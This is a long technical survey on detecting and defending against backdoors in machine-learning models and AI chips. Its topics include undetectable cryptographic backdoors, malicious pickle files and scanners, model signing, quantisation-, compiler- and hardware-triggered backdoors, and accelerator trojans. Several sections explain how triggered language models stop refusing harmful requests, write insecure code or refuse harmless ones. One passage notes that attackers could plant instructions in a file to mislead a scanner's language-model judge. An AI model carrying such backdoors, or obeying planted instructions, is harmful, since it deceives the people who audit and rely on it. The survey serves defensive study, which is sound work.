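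Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, changed the comparison by assuming that an honest contractor would also obfuscate its networks, to protect trade secrets. A tester then can't efficiently distinguish an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated one without, even with all the weights. Their version for language models relies on steganography, which hides a signal in ordinary-looking text. A carmaker could avoid backdoors that depend on obfuscation by refusing to buy obfuscated models.

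Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) asked in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They treated the problem as a game. The attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the changed function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes are also easier to defend than to learn. But if strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, a class that includes practical neural networks.

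### What poisoning cannot plant

In all these constructions, the attacker builds the model or controls its random numbers. An attacker who only poisons training data has less power, because the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that, as a result, no such rule can be both easy for the attacker to plant and too hard for anyone else to learn.

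Suppose an attacker plants the backdoor by training a model on 1,000 examples, each labelled according to the secret rule. An inspector with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training procedure and get a copy of the rule that is about as accurate as the attacker's. If the rule were too hard to learn from those examples, the attacker's training wouldn't have planted it either.

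Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, both the attack and the inspector's reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The result assumes that the inspector has examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", which the model's weights don't provide. These might come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model, or from an investigation after an attack. The result also covers only poison that carries the secret in its labels, not images that the attacker has optimised using the secret or changes made directly to the weights. It therefore limits a stranger who posts mislabelled photographs of traffic signs, but not the carmaker's contractor.

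### Limits on the number of queries

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the tester's computing time. Hwang and Seok allow unlimited computation and count only how many times the tester must query the model to find a working trigger. They present two families of models whose triggers are equally effective, but finding one takes many more queries in one family than in the other.

The gap between the easy and hard families widens quickly as they grow. If each family contains $3\cdot 2^{j-1}$ models, with $j$ at least 3, the easy family needs at most $j$ queries and the hard one up to $2^{j-1}-1$. With 1,572,864 possible models, those limits are 20 queries for the easy family and 524,287 for the hard one. In the easy family, the inspector can use the wrong labels a model returns to halve the number of remaining candidates with each query. In the hard family, an unlucky inspector eliminates only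 one candidate per query. If the inspector learns only whether the target label appeared, both families can take 1,572,863 queries. Allowing a fixed chance of failure doesn't change how fast these numbers grow.

A real inspector wouldn't have a list of possible models and might try random triggers instead. Hwang and Seok give a number of queries that would be enough. Suppose one trigger in a million works, and every trigger's success rate is at least 25 percentage points away from the threshold for "working". Testing about 3.7 million triggers with 157 queries each, or some 580 million queries in total, is then enough for a 95% chance of finding one that works. A method that learns from each answer could need far fewer.

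### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

The carmaker can prevent the rigged-weights backdoor by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the contractor used them. This works if the contractor only provides computing power, but is much harder if the carmaker is also paying for the contractor's expertise and can't specify the training procedure.

Smoothing works on a finished model, whoever trained it. The carmaker adds random noise to each photograph, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and averages the scores. The hope is that a trigger made of small, precise changes gets lost in the noise. For a model whose score runs from −1 ("speed limit") to 1 ("stop"), the smoothed score is

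$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+t)\big]$$

and for any two images $x$ and $x'$, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This guarantee needs no assumption about $h$, so it holds even if the contractor designed the model to defeat the carmaker.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5. The signature trigger changes 513 values by 1/255 each, which moves the image a distance of √513/255 ≈ 0.089. The smoothed score can change by at most 0.68, so a stop sign that scored 0.9 would still score at least 0.22, and the classifier would still label it a stop sign.

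Averaging the scores of about 740 noisy copies gives the smoothed score to within 0.1 with 95% probability, which is a lot of computation for a moving car. The noise can also make the classifier less accurate. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the images are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of input values. That bound is too loose to be useful for noise as strong as in this example, so the carmaker would have to measure the accuracy on its own clean photographs, which it can do without knowing whether there is a backdoor.

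A contractor who expects smoothing can design a trigger that makes larger changes to the image, as the green sticker already does. If the sticker covers five by five pixels, it can move the image a distance of up to √75 ≈ 8.7. At that distance, the guarantee allows the score to change by up to 67, but the whole scale is only 2 wide.

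## How are a model's code, files and compiled versions checked?

The carmaker's contractor delivers the classifier as a set of files. The carmaker has to open those files before it can scan the weights for backdoors, and some formats let a file run programs on the computer that opens it. Later, the carmaker's engineers will round the weights, compile the model and load it onto a chip, and each step can change what the classifier does.

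### Files that run code when opened

The best-known unsafe format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. A pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as those that create a list, but some fetch a function by name from the software on the computer, and others call that function with arguments stored in the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this flexibility allows pickle to store complicated models. It also allows an attacker to pass commands to the operating system, which run before the classifier receives any photographs.

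Besides the roughly 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024, Kellas and colleagues cite uploaded pickle files that stole passwords, collected details of the victim's system or let the attacker run commands remotely. They also cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

Other formats have the same weakness. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers define a layer with their own Python function and stores that function's code in the model file. According to Smith and Ingram, newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks such code, but they still load files from older versions under the old rules, so an attacker can bypass safe mode by supplying a file in the old format.

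In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contained them. Newer models seem to use pickle much less, though the two figures don't measure the change precisely because the first count included older repositories.

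### What file scanners catch and miss

A file scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. ModelScan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags everything that isn't on a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. Qin and colleagues tested all three scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

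| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files passed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner failed to process, so ModelScan's 8.4% error rate understates how often it fails. A carmaker should treat any file its scanner can't process as one that hasn't passed.

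Many false alarms come from functions with both good and bad uses, such as `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Harmless models from the YOLO family of object detectors use it during loading, but an attacker could use it to reach a forbidden function. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in the popular repositories "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

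A model file is often an archive with a pickle program inside, and a scanner may fail to find a program that the loading software would find. None of the three older scanners could process seven test files of this kind. A file can also change the table that links numbers to functions and then refer to a function by its number, so the dangerous function's name never appears where a scanner expects it. ModelScan did not flag either of the two test files that did this.

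DITTO avoids the archive problem by using the normal loading software to find the pickle program. It then simulates the program, recording risky steps instead of running them, and discards the steps that don't contribute to them. For one malicious file on Hugging Face, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which fetched a Python function that runs text as code and applied it to the attacker's text. Finally, DITTO uses a language model to assess whether the remaining steps are a normal part of loading.

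DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO still flagged the file when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but a determined attacker would try many versions of the instructions.

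If all 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories were harmless, a scanner with PickleScan's false-positive rate would produce about 2,700 false alarms to review, and one with DITTO's rate would produce about 67.

### Formats that hold only weights

A safer approach is to use a format that can't contain instructions. Hugging Face released one called SafeTensors in 2022. It stores the weights as plain data, so loading a file doesn't call functions chosen by its author. But many repositories keep an old pickle copy next to the SafeTensors one, and a program that loads the pickle copy isn't protected.

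For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 15.4% contained a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which instead analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 36 belonged to the YOLO family.

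These measures protect the computer that loads the model, but not against a backdoor in the weights, since a poisoned classifier consists of ordinary numbers. SafeTensors also doesn't store the code that connects the layers, so the carmaker still has to get that code from a library or the contractor and check it.

### What a signature proves

The carmaker can use a hash to check that a file arrived unaltered, but an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature would expose the replacement, because the attacker can't forge it without the contractor's private key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a common tool for signing models of any format and size, developed within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way and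 describes the signed object as a list of all the model's files with a hash for each. The carmaker checks the signature on the list with the contractor's public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with those on the list.

A valid signature proves that someone with the contractor's key signed exactly these files, but not that the files are harmless. Google (2025) says signing guarantees that users can trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the systems that trained it. The carmaker can't assume this about a contractor it suspects.

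Signatures also protect only what they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates, which add text around a user's message, and the code that wraps the model. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop this attack. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models, but operators still had to set up the check by hand when serving them.

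Any conversion of the model also changes its hash. As *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, someone has to measure and sign the model again after every transformation. If the carmaker's engineers round the weights, the contractor's signature no longer applies to the file that goes into the car. OpenSSF plans to add information about training data and hardware to its signatures, making them more like a bill of materials, which lists what went into a product. A signature on that list would prove who wrote it but wouldn't prove that the list was accurate.

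### Flaws in the libraries

The software used to train and run a model can have flaws even if the model itself has not been tampered with. Smith and Ingram describe one in LangChain, a library that connects language models to other programs. A component for solving maths problems passed the model's output to a Python function that runs text as code, so someone who could influence the output could run their own code. They also describe mistakes in the automated build system of TensorFlow, a widely used training library. These mistakes could have let an attacker publish a malicious release.

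Static analysis looks for such flaws by examining source code without running it. For the LangChain flaw, an analyser could trace the path from the model's output to the function that runs it. But analysers also report paths that no real input could take, so a person has to sort through the results.

Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but random inputs seldom trigger flaws that depend on rare conditions. If a library crashes only when a 32-bit field in a model file has one particular value, a fuzzer trying 10,000 random values a second would need about five days on average to find it. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping any input that reaches new parts of the code and varying it further.

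AI systems now search code as well. Chaliasos and Pham (*AI meets Cryptography 1*, 2026) ran their AI auditing system on CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare, and confirmed seven bugs, which Cloudflare has fixed. One completely broke the access control in an encryption scheme, and another lost precision in a calculation with decimal numbers. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes can miss bugs like these, because the program may keep running and give a wrong result. CIRCL isn't a machine-learning library, so this is only indirect evidence of how well AI systems would search one. The number of confirmed bugs also doesn't show how many remain.

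Wrong results are a particular problem in machine-learning libraries, which consist largely of arithmetic. Testers can look for them by running the same calculation on two implementations and comparing the answers, allowing for ordinary rounding differences. Some backdoors depend on small differences, but Chen and colleagues note that earlier tests of compilers typically ignored all but large ones.

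### Backdoors that appear after the check

Some model files contain a computational graph, a list of the model's operations and how they connect. *ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor made of extra operations in this graph. When a prompt starts with a particular phrase, these operations add a fixed set of numbers to a language model's activations, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally not the graph, so it may not remove such a backdoor. Comparing the graph with the model's published design would reveal the extra operations, if a trustworthy design exists.

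Another type of backdoor is absent from the model that the inspector checks and appears when the user quantises it, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. If every weight is rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different models turn into the same quantised model. An attacker can therefore make a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes harmful when quantised. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with language models that, once quantised, wrote insecure code, refused reasonable requests or inserted advertising.

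When the rounding in quantisation switches on an unwanted behaviour, scanning the original weights checks the wrong model. Testing the quantised model may be quite effective, because the behaviour is already switched on. For example, a tester can notice a model adding advertising to ordinary answers without knowing a secret phrase.

Compilers create a similar opportunity by rearranging arithmetic. One of the examples from Chen and colleagues is a tiny model that calculates the first expression below, which the compiler simplifies to the second:

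$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.1x+0.2$$

A model and its compiled version are mathematically equivalent but can round numbers differently. In the backdoored models that Chen and colleagues built, one layer amplifies this difference when the trigger is present, and later layers turn the result into the attacker's chosen answer. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the models before compilation.

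Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for a compiled model: it gives the same scores as the original on every possible input, the same final answers on every input, or the same final answers on a sample of inputs. The compilers they tested failed the first standard, and nobody can check the second by trying every input. The third is practical but weak. If 100 random images get the same label before and after compilation, the labels could still differ on up to about 3% of all images (at 95% confidence).

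*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* extended the attack to language models. Across four open models and four tasks, its backdoors worked about 90% of the time after compilation, while accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. The compiled version is harder to scan with white-box methods such as trigger inversion, because compilation removes much of the structure they rely on.

### One file on two chips

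The attacks above require the user to quantise or compile the model. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that requires neither, because its trigger is the type of chip the model runs on. Different processors add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Loose and colleagues first trained a language model to enlarge these differences until its activations clearly showed which chip it was running on. They then trained the later layers to behave differently depending on the chip.

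One of their models was meant to write insecure code on an NVIDIA A100 and behave normally on an NVIDIA H200, the chip they assumed an auditor would use. On difficult programming tasks, it wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. Before the second stage of training, the rate was 11.8%. An auditor with only an H200 would have seen little cause for concern, because the H200 rate varied by about three percentage points between runs.

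The chip signal was easy to disrupt. In a simpler version that only marked which chip the model was running on, removing the smallest 10% of the weights cut the success rate from 100% to below 1%. Running the model in float32, a 32-bit number format with smaller rounding errors, had the same effect, though it slows the model down. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who planned for these countermeasures might get around them.

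In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated another backdoor of this type, described in *Weight2Shell* (2026). Researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, an AI coding agent that had permission to run commands. When the language model behind Codex ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When the model ran on a remote A100, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no code that checked the device's name.

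The trigger is a difference in how the machines handle very small numbers. The model's weights use a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Its smallest normal positive value is $2^{-126}$, and the positive values between that and zero are called subnormal numbers. Doubling $2^{-130}$ should give $2^{-129}$, which the format can represent exactly. CertiK performed this calculation on 4,096 positive and negative values. The A100 got every result right, and the Mac returned zero every time.

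A zero can switch off part of a network. In the models that CertiK used, a unit's activation is the product of two numbers,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that is zero when the gate value $g$ is zero. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), CertiK trained a gate whose tiny value survives on the A100 and becomes zero on the Mac. The rest of the network can multiply a tiny number back up to a useful size, but multiplying zero gives zero.

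*Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026) reports a second experiment, with a model of 14 billion weights. The original model refused all 20 test requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered model still refused them on the Mac, but none of its answers on the A100 contained a typical refusal. For 18 further requests, 17 of its answers showed signs of refusal on the Mac and none did on the A100. The automatic scoring checked only for refusal phrases, so these figures don't measure how often the model gave harmful help.

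Switching to float32 stopped the FloatDoor marker but may not stop Weight2Shell. Float32 is more precise, but its smallest normal value is also $2^{-126}$, so $2^{-130}$ is still subnormal. Making every machine treat subnormal numbers as zero would remove this particular difference. The model would then behave everywhere as it does on the Mac, which is safe in the refusal experiment but dangerous in the Calculator experiment. An auditor's test results would at least hold on the user's machine.

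Antipov reports that CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run, repeating the tests after any change of hardware, driver or software, and limiting what an AI agent may do. For the carmaker, this means testing the classifier on the car's own chip.

### A trojan that counts to five

A compiler that has been tampered with can also add a backdoor while it translates a clean model. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a quantised network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be reconfigured after manufacture. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered FINN so that it added a hardware trojan to the circuit. Anyone able to change the compiler, such as a rogue developer, could do the same without access to the training data or the trained model. The model file doesn't change, so a scan of its weights would not find the trojan.

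The trojan is in the last layer, where the circuit calculates the logits. It counts the images the chip has processed. In periodic mode it activates on every fifth image, and in persistent mode it stays active from the fifth image onwards. Its payload adds 255 to the logit for class 3, subtracts 255 from it, or swaps the logits of two classes.

Ahmed and colleagues tested all six combinations on a real FPGA board, using one network that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) and another that recognises objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10).

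| Payload | Active on | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to class 3 | every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Add to class 3 | fifth image onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | fifth image onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from class 3 | every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
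| Subtract from class 3 | fifth image onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The worst accuracy figures are what one would expect from a chip that classifies almost every image as "3", since about a tenth of the test images belong to that class. In periodic mode, the chip processes four-fifths of the images normally, so the expected accuracy on MNIST is 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12% ≈ 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%.

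FINN simulates its circuits at selected stages and compares the output with a golden reference, in this case the known correct output. But each check uses a single input and resets the circuit's state first, so the trojan's counter never gets past one and the circuit passes no matter how many checks are run.

The trojan's other traces were small. The circuit needed at most 6.71% more of the FPGA's basic logic elements for the digit network and 2.50% more for the larger one. On-chip power changed by no more than 11 milliwatts, and usually fell. A buyer without a clean version of the circuit for comparison would have no reason to suspect these figures.

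To catch this trojan, a tester has to run at least five images in a row without a reset and compare each output with the software model's. It is best to compare all ten logits, because an extra 255 on one of them would be obvious on the fifth image, even if that image shows a 3 and the final answer is still correct. Comparing only the final answers takes longer, because subtracting from class 3 changes the answer only for images that the network would otherwise label "3", or about one in ten. In periodic mode, the trojan would have to act about 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which takes 145 images.

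An attacker can defeat any fixed test by making the trojan wait for a higher count. Ahmed and colleagues note that their count of five was a setting, and that a larger one would add almost nothing to the circuit. Suppose the trojan waits for 100 million images. The CIFAR-10 circuit processes 1,995 images a second, so a test on the board would take about 14 hours to reach that count. A simulator that managed ten images a second would take 116 days. A car that classifies 30 images a second would get there after about 930 hours of driving. A count large enough to need a 64-bit counter could outlast any test, but a trojan that takes centuries to trigger is no use to the attacker.

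The reset that hides the trojan from FINN's check could also help the defender. The carmaker could test the chip on a million images in a row, which takes just over eight minutes at the CIFAR-10 circuit's speed, and then reset it after every million images in use. A trojan set to act after up to a million images would do so during the test, and one with a higher count would be reset before reaching it. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this defence, and an attacker could get around it with a counter that survives the reset or a trigger that depends on the image. They plan to study image-dependent triggers next.

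## What would a hardware trojan in an AI chip do, and has one been found?

The altered FINN compiler put a trojan into a circuit built for one network. Factories usually make accelerators before anyone has trained the models that will run on them, so a saboteur usually has to choose a payload that works on any model or find a way to add the details later.

### From licensed blocks to a packaged chip

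A company that designs an accelerator licenses ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms and writes the rest in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Design software produces the layout, and the foundry prints it onto a silicon wafer in many layers. A packaging company or the foundry then cuts the wafer into dies and mounts each one on a base with electrical contacts. Data-centre accelerators usually have stacks of memory in the same package.

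| Step | What a saboteur could change | What the saboteur has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed block | That block, in every chip that uses it | Readable code for the block, but not for the rest of the chip |
| Design house | Any part of the design | The full code and its documentation |
| Design software | The netlist or layout it produces | The whole design, but only through automatic rules |
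| Foundry | The layout or the masks | Geometric shapes whose purpose the saboteur has to work out |
| Packaging | The choice of die, or the parts around it | Finished dies, whose circuits are very hard to alter |

Someone could also intercept the files as they pass between companies. Suppliers encrypt licensed blocks, but the usual standard has known weaknesses that let an attacker decrypt a block, change it and encrypt it again. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that memory inside the processor's package is harder to tap than memory on a separate chip, so some security models treat it as trusted. A buyer who relies on such a model also has to trust whoever assembled the package.

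### Triggers and payloads

The trigger determines who controls the trojan. With a counter, like the one in FINN, the attacker needs no further contact with the chip, but can't cancel the attack or choose which car it affects. If the trigger is a pattern in the data, anyone who can show the system that pattern can activate the trojan. A trojan that responds to a remote command gives the attacker the most control, but needs an outside connection.

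Lee and colleagues describe trojan payloads that leak information, produce faulty outputs or make the device unavailable, for example by draining its battery. An attacker could cause random errors without knowing anything about the model, by corrupting some of the chip's sums, but would need to know which numbers to change to make a classifier mistake one chosen sign for another.

A trojan could leak data slowly through a side channel such as the chip's power use. At one bit per second, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25,000 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. If that key protects the model's files, the attacker can then copy them by some faster route. A trojan that shuts down the chip needs to send only a single signal inside it. The chip's owner will notice as soon as the trojan acts, but too late to prevent the damage.

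### Thirty replaced weights

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within* (2024), made their trojan programmable, so it can be built into a chip before the attacker knows which model the chip will run. The chip leaves the factory with an empty table. Later, an attacker extracts the trained model from a car, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the table, perhaps during a visit to a workshop. Different people can build the trojan and program it without knowing the details of each other's work.

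The researchers built this trojan into the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx, and ran it on an FPGA board. The DPU can't hold a whole network at once, so it fetches the weights from memory in batches. The trojan checks the memory address of each batch against its table. If the address matches, the trojan replaces certain weights as they enter the chip's buffer, before any calculation starts. The copy in memory stays the same, so its hash and signature remain valid and a scan of its weights finds nothing.

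The network recognised German traffic signs. When a square pattern covered 6.25% of the image, the payload made the network classify a stop sign as "right of way". Each changed weight takes up space on the chip, so the backdoor had to change very few. When the researchers penalised the number of changes, two were enough, but these were so large that they disrupted quantisation. Rounding to 8 bits divides the range from the smallest weight to the largest into 255 steps, so one extreme weight alters the size of every step. As a result, 43,739 of the rounded weights changed. When the researchers instead penalised the total size of the changes, they got seven moderate ones, and the other weights rounded as before.

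Quantisation also weakened the backdoor, so seven replacements were no longer enough on the board. With 30 replacements, the backdoor worked on 78.15% of stop signs with the pattern, and further replacements raised this to only about 83%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at around 94%, the same as for the quantised network without the backdoor. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no run time. Warnecke and colleagues give the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That figure matches their share of the final layer's 44,032 weights (1,024 × 43), but the whole network has millions.

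The 0.24% also excludes the extra logic that a chip with a fixed circuit would need to receive the replacement weights covertly. The researchers loaded the weights by updating the FPGA's configuration. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack would carry over to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, whose structure is similar, but they tested it only on the FPGA.

They suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantised network running in software. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not what the trigger was. The comparison might work without a triggered image, because this trojan replaces the weights for every image, which could slightly shift the logits on ordinary photographs too. But it would miss the trojan on a new chip with an empty table, because the outputs would be correct. Shuffling the order in which weights reach the chip would stop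 the trojan from locating its target weights, but wouldn't reveal its presence.

### Trojans for transformers

A trojan can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing one logit, but a language model writes whole sentences. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, addressed this by splitting the backdoor between the chip and the model. Their attacker is a supplier that can alter both because it receives a customer's model and builds a custom accelerator for it.

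In one layer of the model, the trojan compares up to eight pairs of activations. It activates if

$$s_p\,(h_{a_p}-h_{b_p})>0 \quad\text{for every pair } p$$

where $h_{a_p}$ and $h_{b_p}$ are the two activations in the pair, and $s_p$ is 1 or −1 depending on which of them has to be larger. Each condition holds for roughly half of all inputs. If eight such conditions were independent, all of them would hold by chance at one token in 256, and about 86% of 500-token answers would set off the trojan. The attacker therefore edits the model's weights so that the trigger produces the right pattern and other text rarely does.

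Once triggered, the trojan overwrites a few activations with unusual values at a single token in two or three later layers. Other edited weights respond to these values by starting the attacker's chosen reply, and the model writes the rest to suit the user's prompt.

In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, the trojan made the model refuse 99.9% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 3.3% for the edited model without the trojan. A different version made the model comply with 82% of harmful requests, compared with 3% without the trojan. The trigger can also be a word that the model itself writes, which a filter on users' prompts would miss.

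These success rates come from models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. To estimate how much hardware the trojan needs, Amgain and colleagues added it to an open-source FPGA design for a model with about 260,000 weights and used design software to estimate its size and power use. They did not run the whole attack on one physical chip. The software counted only four more lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements, on top of 232,998. This is surprisingly few, since comparing two 32-bit numbers normally takes more than a dozen. Such counts vary a little from run to run, so the software may have used fewer lookup tables elsewhere in the design, and the trojan itself probably needs more than four.

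*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a trojan that adds no circuitry and is triggered only by wear. A multiplier consists largely of full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. Swapping an adder's inputs doesn't change the sum, but it changes which transistors receive which bit, and transistors of one common type wear out faster while their input is 0. If one input is 0 for 10% of the time and another for 90%, swapping them exposes a transistor on the first input to nine times as much stress. A worn transistor switches more slowly, and once a multiplication takes longer than the chip's clock allows, the result can be wrong.

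Heidary and Joardar tested this in simulation. Rewiring the adders on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier increased its delay after four years by 29% or 48% compared with normal ageing, depending on the type of multiplier. When they rewired every path in one type, 16% of all possible pairs of inputs took too long. Accuracy hardly changed in the first years because manufacturers leave a margin for ageing. After four years, the average loss of accuracy was 51% for image classifiers and 14% for the transformer they tested, a text classifier called BERT. The attacker can't choose which answers go wrong, but the owner would probably mistake the failure for ordinary wear.

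| Demonstration | Trigger | Payload | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | A pattern in the image, after someone programs the trojan | Stop sign becomes "right of way" | FPGA board |
| Ahmed and colleagues (FINN) | Number of images processed | Altered logits | FPGA board |
| Amgain and colleagues | Order of certain activations | Refusals, negative opinions or harmful answers | Circuit designed for an FPGA; success measured separately on larger models |
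| Heidary and Joardar | Years of use | Calculation errors | Simulation |

None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU. Outside researchers can't add a trojan to one because they don't have its design or control a factory that makes it. The results show that small trojans can do serious damage in accelerators, but not how hard it would be for an insider to hide one in a commercial GPU.

### The public record

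As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. Even *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), which argues that such attacks are practical, acknowledges that there have been no widespread reports of them. This is only weak evidence that no such trojans exist, because few people could find one. According to Warnecke and colleagues, an inspector would have to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the netlist, and then recognise the trojan in an unfamiliar design.

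Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports on research showing that attackers could hack the hardware behind major AI models to make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Faulty answers alone don't imply a trojan, because an attacker can also interfere with a chip made without one. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly accesses some rows of memory until bits flip in neighboring rows.

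The closest case to a confirmed backdoor in silicon is the ProASIC3, an FPGA for military and industrial use. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of the security company Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They had used side-channel measurements to extract a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions in the chip's test port. They reported that someone with the key could read out the customer's design and replace the keys that protected it, and that no update could fix chips already in use.

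The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing the chip with a way around its customers' security. It said the functions were a factory test facility that it disabled in all the chips it shipped. It also said it couldn't confirm or refute the findings because the researchers hadn't given it the technical details or access to their equipment. The security researcher Robert Graham pointed out that there was no evidence for some news reports' claims that China was to blame, and thought the functions were probably left over from debugging. The extracted key is evidence of an undocumented way into the chip, but not of sabotage, since a test port that the designers left in place would look the same.

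In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had subcontractors add tiny spy chips to server motherboards from the US company Supermicro. The story cited 17 unnamed people and listed Apple and Amazon among the victims. Both companies and Supermicro denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has produced an altered board for independent examination. The alleged spy chips would have been extra parts on a circuit board, which an inspector could find without examining the inside of a processor.

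The dispute over Nvidia's H20 does concern an AI accelerator. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold in China. According to TRT World, the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for location tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects this to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May that would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. If anything, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought the chips lacked such a feature, so it is not evidence that the H20 already had one.

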